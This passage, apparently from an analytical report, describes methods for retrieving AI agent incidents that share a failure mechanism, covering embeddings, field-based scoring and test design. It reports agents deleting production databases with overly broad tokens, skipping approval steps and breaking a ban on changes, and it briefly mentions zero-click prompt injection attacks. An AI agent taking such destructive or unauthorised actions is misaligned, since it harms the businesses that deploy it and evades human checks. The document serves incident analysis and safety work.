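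One part of BRIGHT closely resembles same-mechanism matching. According to *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), the task is to find solved mathematics problems that use the same theorem as a new one. Two such problems may be about quite different things, just as an incident involving an inbox and one involving a fleet of technicians may have the same faulty stop. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists Seed-1.5-Embedding, which it groups with methods tailored to reasoning, at 27.2 on BRIGHT as a whole and only 12.2 on one set of competition problems.

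Incident reports are ordinary prose, so they may be easier to match than mathematical notation. BRIGHT's StackExchange questions are closer in language to incident reports, and Seed-1.5-Embedding scored between 19.1 and 46.9 on them. The wrong answers to these questions include web pages that are on topic but do not meet the questioner's need. An investigator has a similar problem when a search for excessive permissions returns another report of a deleted database.

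### Why the mechanism gets lost

Names take up much of an incident report. The PocketOS summary in the AI Incident Database has 56 words, of which ten are in company and product names and only four describe the "broadly scoped API token". Fayyaz and colleagues tested how names affect embedding models by editing documents so that only one feature changed at a time. The models gave higher scores to documents that repeated the name in the query and to documents that spelled it exactly the same way. In a harder test, one document repeated the name but didn't contain the answer, while the other contained the answer among unrelated sentences. Even the better models scored the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time, which shows that a repeated name can affect a document's score more than the fact a reader wants. The figure does not predict how often an incident search will fail,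 because these were older models answering factual questions and the researchers designed the harder test to fool them.

A shared tool or vendor name is poor evidence that two incidents happened in the same way. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls matching by these names the most obvious way to link incidents to deployed systems, "and the least reliable". A popular model appears in incidents from many unrelated uses, and an incident relevant to a deployed system may involve a different model. A search for "Claude" could return both the PocketOS deletion and the espionage campaign that attackers allegedly automated with Claude Code.

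Journalists' stock phrases also affect text similarity. The words "deletes entire company database" appear in the headlines of four of the eight reports that the AI Incident Database lists for Replit and PocketOS. Headlines for both cases also use "goes rogue" and quote the agent's confession. The five Kiro headlines are about an outage and Amazon's attempt to blame its employees. A program that compares these articles treats the difference in reporting as a difference between the incidents.

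News articles tend to begin with the most striking result and give the technical explanation later. Fayyaz and colleagues found that models gave a document a lower score when the sentence containing the answer was farther from the beginning. An embedding may therefore reflect a deletion described in the first paragraph more than the token permissions described in the twelfth. Other decisive facts, such as how the PocketOS agent got its token, are missing from the summary, so no search method can recover them.

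Text similarity also handles negation poorly. "The agent asked for approval" and "the agent did not ask for approval" describe opposite behaviour in nearly the same words. If seven different words describe one case and the same seven plus "not" describe another, the word-count cosine is 7 / (√7 × √8), or 0.94. Learned embeddings have not reliably solved this. *NevIR* (2023), a benchmark for negation in search, found that models which embed the query and the document separately did worse than random ranking, while cross-encoders, which score the two together, did slightly better than random. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with newer models and found that only cross-encoders and language models that reorder a whole list of results performed reasonably on both of its negation tests.

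In reports of agent incidents, negation can distinguish a checkpoint that worked from one the agent skipped, or data the user recovered from data nobody could recover. The method in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* may lose this information because it removes "stop words", common words that supposedly carry little meaning, before it makes an embedding. Many standard lists of stop words include "no" and "not". Removing them would do little harm when the aim is to match reports to a story, such as the bear repellent one. In the same study, the two cross-encoders ranked the right incident in the top three for only 51% and 67% of reports, well below the embedding models. The best method for matching reports to incidents may therefore be a poor one for comparing what the agents did.

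Compressing a report into a single embedding makes all of these problems worse, because the embedding has to represent the product, the victim, the company's reply and the journalist's commentary as well as the cause. Cosine similarity then gives one score for the whole text, so readers can't tell whether a high score comes from the same permissions, the same product or the same style of headline. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second embedding from extracted event details to reduce the influence of unrelated background.

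### Where text similarity works well

Matching reports to events is useful for filing new articles and removing duplicates. Text search matches them quickly, even when one journalist writes "robot" and another writes "automated machine".

Text similarity works better when everyone describes a mechanism in the same distinctive terms. Reports of prompt injection attacks often mention hidden instructions, and the EchoLeak attack on Copilot and a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent were both called "zero-click". A search for one could plausibly find the other, even though the products come from different companies. Excessive permissions have no such standard vocabulary, so reporters may write about a token, a role, access controls or user error.

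Text search also needs no coding, since every record already has some text. Paeth and colleagues argue that databases increasingly need a lightweight way to relate similar incidents as the same AI products spread to more users. Text search partly meets that need, provided that users treat the results as candidates to read rather than findings about cause.

The car crash in the table shows that text similarity can find incidents on the same topic but miss a closer match. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 320*, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in California. All three text matches are about driving, and two involve Teslas, so they would be relevant to someone studying driver assistance. But they don't include a fatal crash in Indiana that the editors had linked to Incident 320, in which another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. The Indiana record has five reports,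 while the three text matches have between 22 and 27.

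## Building and testing retrieval that follows the criteria

A search tool for agent incidents can still use text similarity to gather reports and find candidates, as long as the coded fields decide which candidates failed in the same way. The work has five steps:

1. Merge the reports of one event into one record.
2. Extract a value for each field, with the passage that supports it.
3. Fetch possible matches by text and by fields.
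4. Re-rank them by mechanism.
5. Show the reasons for each match.

Nobody appears to have built the whole sequence for agent incidents, but researchers have built and measured most of the parts, some of them for cloud outages or security alerts.

### Merging the reports of one event

RiskNet, the dataset that groups news reports into AI incidents, has a detailed method for the first step. Zhang and colleagues had 264,776 reports of specific events to sort. Comparing every pair would have meant about 35 billion comparisons, so they ran two searches per report to find likely matches. One search compared embeddings of the full texts. The other compared embeddings of details that a language model had extracted, such as who was involved, what caused the event and how it ended. Each search returned the 150 most similar reports.

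A classifier then judged the pairs. The researchers trained it on reports that the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC had already grouped. As non-matches, they used reports that ranked high in the searches but belonged to a different incident. This is sensible because a classifier learns little from obviously unrelated pairs.

Matched pairs of reports are hard to combine into groups. If report A matches report B, and B matches C, a program that chains matches will group all three even if A and C describe different events. One wrong match can therefore join two large groups. When the researchers tried chaining, they got one group of more than 260,000 reports, close to the size of the whole collection. They then let a report join a group only if it matched every report already in it. The largest group in the finished dataset has 151 reports.

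The test results show why they needed such a strict rule. The classifier judged 244,489 pairs and predicted 14,959 matches. Its precision was 50.6%, so about 7,570 of those matches were right and 7,390 were wrong. Its recall was 82.2%, which implies about 9,210 real matches in all. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Same event | Different events | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Predicted match** | 7,570 | 7,390 | 14,960 |
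| **Predicted non-match** | 1,640 | 227,890 | 229,530 |
| **Total** | 9,210 | 235,280 | 244,490 |

The classifier was 96.3% accurate. But about 96.2% of the pairs were non-matches, so a program that always answered "different events" would have been almost as accurate without finding any matches.

The groups were much better than the pairs. Zhang and colleagues matched predicted groups to real incidents one to one and scored each overlap from 0 to 1. If an incident had five reports and the program grouped four of them, the score would be 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89. The average over all incidents was 0.895. A wrong match seldom harms a larger group, because a stray report must also match every other member to join. This strict rule also splits some real incidents, and the program made 476 groups from the reports of 351 incidents.

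The rule protects small groups least. One wrong match is enough to merge two single reports into one record, and agent incidents often have few reports. An editor should therefore check any merger that depends on a single match, because a record that mixed two companies' deletion incidents could combine one agent's permissions with the other's instructions.

### Extracting fields and fetching candidates

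The second step gives every record the same structure. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built a program that matches reports of past laboratory incidents to new project documents. According to the University of Chicago Data Science Clinic's *Argonne Fermi*, the uneven quality of the human-written incident summaries made the matching worse.

A program can extract the supporting passage along with the answer. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (Saha and Hoi, 2022) used about 2,000 investigations of incidents in Salesforce's cloud services. Language models received questions such as "What caused the incident?" and marked the words in the document that answered them. Experts reviewed a sample of 320 root-cause documents and found 79% of the marked passages exactly right.

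These documents suited the method unusually well because engineers had written a section on the root cause of each incident. A news report about an agent may have no such section, so the program must be able to return "unknown". Software can also check that every quotation appears word for word in its source, which would catch an invented quotation but not a real one that fails to support the value. For example, a sentence saying that an agent had access to a server does not show that it had more access than the task required.

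RiskNet's pair of searches is a good model for the third step, with one change. Its second search uses the details of the event, which help to recognise the same event again. To find incidents that share a mechanism, the second search should instead use the trigger, the agent's authority, its action and the other mechanism fields.

The AIID has fewer than 2,000 incidents, so a program could compare a new case with every coded record. Nearly all the records are still uncoded, so the program would also need text search to cover those. It should combine the results of both searches before re-ranking them, because re-ranking cannot recover a case that neither search found. Someone can then code the most promising uncoded candidates, which is far less work than coding the whole database first.

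### A score that allows for missing values

The simplest way to re-rank is to count the fields on which two incidents agree, giving more weight to the important ones. Fields that are unknown for either incident drop out:

score = weight of the known fields that agree / weight of all known fields

coverage = weight of all known fields / weight of all fields

This example compares PocketOS with Replit and Kiro on four fields, using illustrative weights. To keep the arithmetic short, the trigger is either attacker or no attacker, authority means only whether the agent's access was wider than its task required, and control means the approval step.

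| Field | Weight | PocketOS | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 | No attacker | No attacker | No attacker |
| Authority | 3 | Wider than the task | Matched the task | Wider than the task |
| Action | 2 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Control | 2 | Absent | Skipped | Skipped |
| **Score with PocketOS** | | – | (3 + 2) / 10 = **0.5** | (3 + 3 + 2) / 10 = **0.8** |

Kiro now ranks above Replit, whereas ranking by shared words put Replit above Kiro. However, accounts of Kiro's approval step conflict. If a coder enters "unknown" for control, Kiro scores 8/8 = 1.0 with 80% coverage.

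The score has gone up because less is known, so it should be read with the coverage. Together they give the range of scores possible once the missing facts are known. The lowest is the score times the coverage, 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, which applies if the unknown field differs. The highest adds the missing 20%, giving 1.0, and applies if the field matches. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among its later safeguards, so review may not have been compulsory in December 2025. In that case, "absent" could be the right code, and the two incidents would agree on all four fields.

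Sorting by the lowest possible score stops poorly documented incidents from rising to the top, but some of them may be the best matches. A search tool could put pairs with less than half the weight known in a separate list, so that an investigator can decide whether to look for more evidence.

### Setting the weights

In the example, Kiro ranks above Replit whatever the weights are, as long as authority has some weight, because Kiro matches PocketOS on everything that Replit does and on authority as well.

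The allowed values for the trigger matter more. The full criteria divide incidents without an attacker into environment faults (PocketOS and probably Replit) and ordinary requests. Kiro was asked to repair a live system, so the fault was what it had to fix, and the incident is coded "ordinary request". With these values, Kiro loses the three points for the trigger and falls to 0.5, level with Replit. The order then depends on whether authority has more weight than the trigger.

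One remedy is to give partial credit for values that are close. If "environment fault" and "ordinary request" count as half a match, Kiro scores (1.5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.65 and Replit stays at 0.5. But the designer has to choose which values are close, and a designer who already believes PocketOS resembles Kiro could easily choose the values that confirm it. The designer should therefore fix the choice before anyone sees the rankings.

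Common values also inflate the score. Replit, PocketOS, Kiro and OpenClaw all involved a deletion and no attacker, so any two of them match on five of the ten points before permissions or approval are compared. Among accidental deletions, a score of 0.5 is therefore almost no evidence of a shared mechanism. A search tool could give more weight to matches on rare values, as BM25 does with rare words. It should also avoid counting one fact twice. When the trigger is an attacker's input, the field for unintended tool use will usually be "turned by an attacker", so giving both fields full weight would overstate the similarity.

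The right weights also depend on the question. OpenClaw and the telecom bot score zero on the four fields above because action is the only field known for both, and one deleted emails while the other sent technicians. Someone investigating a failed stop command could add a field for the chance to stop, with a weight of 4. The pair would match on that field and score 4/6 = 0.67, with a coverage of 6/14, or 43%. This is too little evidence to establish a shared mechanism, but enough to put the telecom bot on a reading list.

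A program could learn the weights from examples instead. RiskNet's classifier does this, combining seven yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether the harm type is the same, with the similarity of ten text fields. But it is trained to recognise the same event, so its weights would be poorly suited to searching by mechanism. The same method could work with enough pairs of incidents that experts had compared by mechanism. Until then, it is safer to set the weights by hand, publish them, and report whether the top results change when each weight is halved or doubled.

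### Showing the reasons

The results page should list the fields that agree, differ or are unknown, with the supporting passages, because an engineer can't spot a mistake from a score of 0.8 alone. For PocketOS and Kiro, it could take passages from Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a repost on bubbles.town, and coverage of Kiro by Reuters, The Decoder and PYMNTS (in *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*).

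| Field | PocketOS | Kiro | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "misusing a root API token" (Hackread) | "broader permissions than expected" (The Decoder) | Agree |
| Action | "deleted the company's entire production database" (Hackread) | "delete and recreate the environment" (Reuters) | Agree |
| Control | "No confirmation step" (bubbles.town) | "by default, Kiro requests authorization" (PYMNTS) | Unknown |

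The last row shows why the passage has to be visible. A program that counted Kiro's default setting as evidence of a working checkpoint would be wrong, because the default does not establish what happened on the day of the incident.

The page should also name the original source of each statement. Reuters took the quotation about the environment from the Financial Times, PYMNTS took Amazon's remark from another news site, and the PocketOS articles retell Jer Crane's account. The five outlets therefore provide only three independent accounts, which come from Crane, Amazon and the people who spoke to the Financial Times.

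The page should show when a match depends on one doubtful value, such as what the Kiro engineer's role was meant to allow. The investigator can then ask whether one control would have prevented both incidents.

### Summaries of intended use

Another design keeps text embeddings but changes the text that is embedded. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the AIID. The method is meant to help organisations find past incidents relevant to a system they use.

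Incident reports describe failures but often omit what the system was for. A company's own documents describe a system's purpose, but mix it with details of data handling and reviews. Trustible has a language model write a short statement of intended use for both the incident and the company's system. The incident's statement is written as somebody could plausibly have written it before deployment. The program then compares the embeddings of the two statements. This way, an incident in which a code-completion tool produced unlicensed code can match another company's coding assistant even if the two products have different names and models.

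The method borrows from Hypothetical Document Embeddings, a search technique in which a language model first writes an imaginary answer to the user's question. The program then searches for texts similar to that answer, because answers tend to resemble each other more than they resemble questions.

This is useful before deployment, when an organisation knows what its system is for but not how it will fail. It does not help separate the failures in the test cases. Replit, PocketOS and Kiro would all get statements about an agent that writes software and maintains systems, so they would match each other about equally well. Kornilova and colleagues give no accuracy figures. They warn that the language model may misrepresent the intended use, and that finding no matching incident is not evidence of low risk.

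The same technique could use summaries of each incident's mechanism. Both PocketOS and Kiro fit the sentence "While repairing a fault, an agent with wider access than it needed deleted a live resource." Replit would need a different sentence, because its agent used access it needed for its work to break a ban on changes. Leaving out company names and headlines would probably improve the matches. But embeddings still handle phrases like "did not ask for approval" poorly, and a language model asked to write a complete sentence may fill in a cause that no source establishes. Mechanism summaries would therefore work better for finding candidates than for replacing the fields.

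### Root causes of cloud outages

Companies that run cloud services have searched past incidents by cause for years. They have an advantage over public databases because their engineers investigate each outage and write down what they find.

Saha and Hoi tested their search on the Salesforce collection by treating each incident in turn as new. They gave the program only the incident's symptom, such as a server with a high processor load, and had it search the other investigations. They then compared the top ten results with the incident's documents and root cause, which they had held back.

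| What they compared (average over ten results) | Random choice | Word search | Embedding search | Embedding search and causal graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole investigation document | 41.0 | 52.1 | 54.7 | – |
| Title | 3.9 | 24.8 | 32.3 | – |
| Words of the root cause | – | 6.4 | 6.9 | 22.3 |

The first two rows measure overlap in short runs of words. The third measures the share of the words in the true root cause that also appeared in the program's proposed causes. All are on a scale from 0 to 100.

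Embedding search scored 54.7, but randomly chosen documents scored 41.0 because engineers fill in similar templates with similar phrases. Without the random score, embedding search would have looked much better than it was. News reports of agent incidents also have stock phrases, so a test of retrieval should always include a random baseline.

The root-cause row is the most relevant to agents. Searching by symptom found incidents with similar titles, but their root causes had hardly any words in common. Embeddings did little better than word search. The score more than tripled when the researchers added a causal graph, a network that links groups of similar symptoms to groups of similar causes seen in past incidents.

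This result supports storing causes separately from symptoms, but it probably overstates how well the method would handle a new failure. The graph already contained the root causes of all the incidents, including the one the researchers treated as unknown. Shared words are also an imperfect measure of a shared cause. Most incidents had no close precedent, with only about 6% sharing at least half of their words on symptom, cause and resolution with an earlier incident. A search for agent incidents should therefore be able to return "no good match".

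*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), a larger study from Microsoft, used 101,308 cloud incidents. A language model first shortened each report to its symptoms, error codes and context, from 864 tokens to 89 in the paper's example. The program embedded these summaries and found the 20 past incidents most similar to a new one. GPT-4 then used those incidents and their known root causes to write a likely root cause for the new one.

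GPT-4's answers scored about 41% higher when it was given relevant past incidents than when it was given random ones, averaged over six measures of similarity to the engineers' own explanation. The gain was 65% on a measure of shared word sequences, about 18% on one meant to capture similarity of meaning, and 2% on another that varies little between methods. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4 copying the wording that engineers use for similar cases. More examples did not always help. When the researchers filled the larger model's input with about 160 past incidents, performance fell by around 10%, which they attribute to irrelevant cases.

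The study evaluated the explanation that GPT-4 wrote after reading the retrieved incidents, but did not test whether those incidents had the same cause as the new one. Symptoms are probably a better guide to causes within one company, where the same services fail repeatedly, than among agents from many companies, as the Replit and PocketOS deletions illustrate.

Microsoft's security software comes closer to comparing incidents by fields. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that finds similar security incidents using structured data about alerts, such as which detector raised them, their category and their severity, rather than written accounts. Microsoft's security experts judged 94% of its suggestions relevant. The system has plenty of reliable data because software records every alert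 in the same format, which nobody yet does for agent incidents. The evaluation did not compare the system with a text search, and "relevant" is a looser standard than "failed in the same way".

### Testing for a shared mechanism

No published test appears to measure whether a search finds agent incidents with the same mechanism. RiskNet and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* both test whether reports describe the same event. Saha and Hoi had experts check 50 searches, but the experts judged whether the results matched the symptoms in the query.

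A suitable test would use perhaps 50 agent incidents as queries. Each search method would return its top five results from the same merged records. The methods should include random choice, BM25, a current embedding model and the field-based score. The tool that Broce and colleagues built for the AIID could also be included, but its matches for agent incidents are so poor that beating only that tool would prove little.

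The organisers would pool all the results, remove duplicates and hide which method found each one. Two experts would then independently judge whether the incidents in each pair failed in the same way or in different ways, or whether there was too little evidence to tell. For each pair judged the same, the expert would name a control that would have prevented both incidents.

The experts must judge from the original sources without seeing the coded fields. If they saw the codes, they would tend to call two incidents similar because the codes agreed, and the test would overstate how well the field-based search works. For the same reason, the people who code the incidents should not judge the pairs, and nobody should adjust the weights after seeing the judgements.

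The main measure would be precision in the top five, which is the share of those results that the experts judged to have the same mechanism. If a text search returns one such case in its top five for a query and the field-based search returns three, their precision is 0.2 and 0.6, respectively. If the experts marked one of the text search's other results "too little evidence", the text search's precision could be 0.2 or 0.4, and the test results should include both values.

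Fifty queries would be enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. If the difference between two methods varied from query to query with a standard deviation of 0.35, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 1.96 × 0.35 / √50 = 0.10. A gain in average score from 0.3 to 0.5 would be clear, but a gain from 0.3 to 0.35 could easily be chance. The margin would be wider if many queries involved the same product or came from the same source.

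Ordinary queries may contain few of the cases that cause the most trouble, so the test also needs two sets of chosen pairs:

- **Similar words, different failure:** Replit and PocketOS.
- **Different words, same failure:** the trading bot and the Brazilian court petition.

A program passes if it ranks the second kind above the first. The organisers should report this result separately from precision on ordinary queries. If they pick the misleading pairs because a text search ranks them high, that search is bound to do badly on them, and its failure would not show how often it misleads people in normal use.

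Experts may also disagree too often for the test to work. PocketOS and Kiro are only a probable match even after a careful comparison. If two experts agreed only slightly more often than chance, no ranking could score well, and the organisers would have to tighten the criteria or restrict the test to incidents with better evidence. The organisers should also record how long the coding took, because a modest gain in precision might not justify hours of work on each record.

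### A new report: the deleted television season

In October 2026, a Swedish incident seemed similar to PocketOS. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet on 14 October. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The agent had allegedly deleted the whole project, destroying many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and postponed the premiere, but did not know about any AI involvement.

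**Merging.** Others reported the story within a day, including Euronews in *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) and Landymore (2026) in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The names of the show, the broadcaster and the production company make these reports easy to match. Later reports are harder to match because they contradict the first about the cause. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* and Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) are about the same event.

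RiskNet's classifier compares the cause and the AI system among other details, so it could fail to match an accusation against an agent with a denial that the agent was at fault. Under the strict grouping rule, one such failure would keep the denial out of the group, and the accusation and denial would end up in separate records. Names and dates should therefore count for more than causes when reports are merged. A filter that keeps only reports of AI failures could also discard the denial before that stage.

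The first field to extract is whether an AI system was involved. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first said it was unclear what had happened but rejected the idea that an agent had acted independently. TV4 later said the loss was caused by "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". Landymore points out that this wording doesn't rule out AI involvement, because giving an agent too much access is also a human error. Priestley reports the conclusion more firmly, as human error with no AI involved.

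TV4's investigation is on the record, which gives it more weight than unnamed sources, but "disputed" is the right value for now because neither side has published logs.

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Disputed | Unnamed sources blame an agent; TV4 denies it |
| Trigger | Unknown | – |
| Task and instructions | Unknown | – |
| Access | Unknown | Reported access to the server, but not what the task required |
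| Action | Delete | All sides agree that the edited season was deleted |
| Unintended tool use | Unknown | – |
| Autonomy | Unknown | TV4 denies that an agent acted independently |
| Checkpoint and chance to stop | Unknown | – |
| Reversibility | Compensable | The backup failed, but the team can recut the season from the raw material |
| Bearer of harm | Mastiff and TV4 | Their roles as deployer and outsider apply only if there was an agent |
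| Outcome | Realized | The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027 |

Reversibility is hard to code for this incident. Aftonbladet's sources described the project as impossible to restore, which is correct for the edited version. Recutting the project is a known way to produce an acceptable substitute, so "compensable" fits. A coder who thought nobody could estimate the work involved might choose "hard to recover". A coder who relied on the early headlines about a lost season might choose "irreversible", which would be wrong.

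**Fetching and re-ranking.** A text search for the Swedish case would probably return Replit and PocketOS, because all three stories are about an agent that supposedly deleted everything. The field-based search would show how little evidence supports those matches. Only one of the four weighted fields, the action, is known, and it carries 20% of the weight. On that field alone, the Swedish case scores 1.0 with each of PocketOS, Replit, Kiro and OpenClaw. The true score for each pair could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0, so the tool should list all four as pairs with too little evidence.

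The results page would show that the incidents matched because they share a deletion, that no other mechanism field is known, and that an agent may not have been involved. It could still point to one useful similarity in the consequences. Lindqvist called the failed backup "the big problem", and PocketOS also found its ordinary backups unavailable when it needed them. Even without knowing who or what deleted the files, an engineer can keep a separate copy and test that it restores.

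Mastiff's server logs could probably settle the main dispute by showing which account ordered the deletion and whether a person or a program was using it. If the logs rule out an agent, the editors should keep the record and mark it as not involving one, because people who remember the first headlines will keep searching for it.
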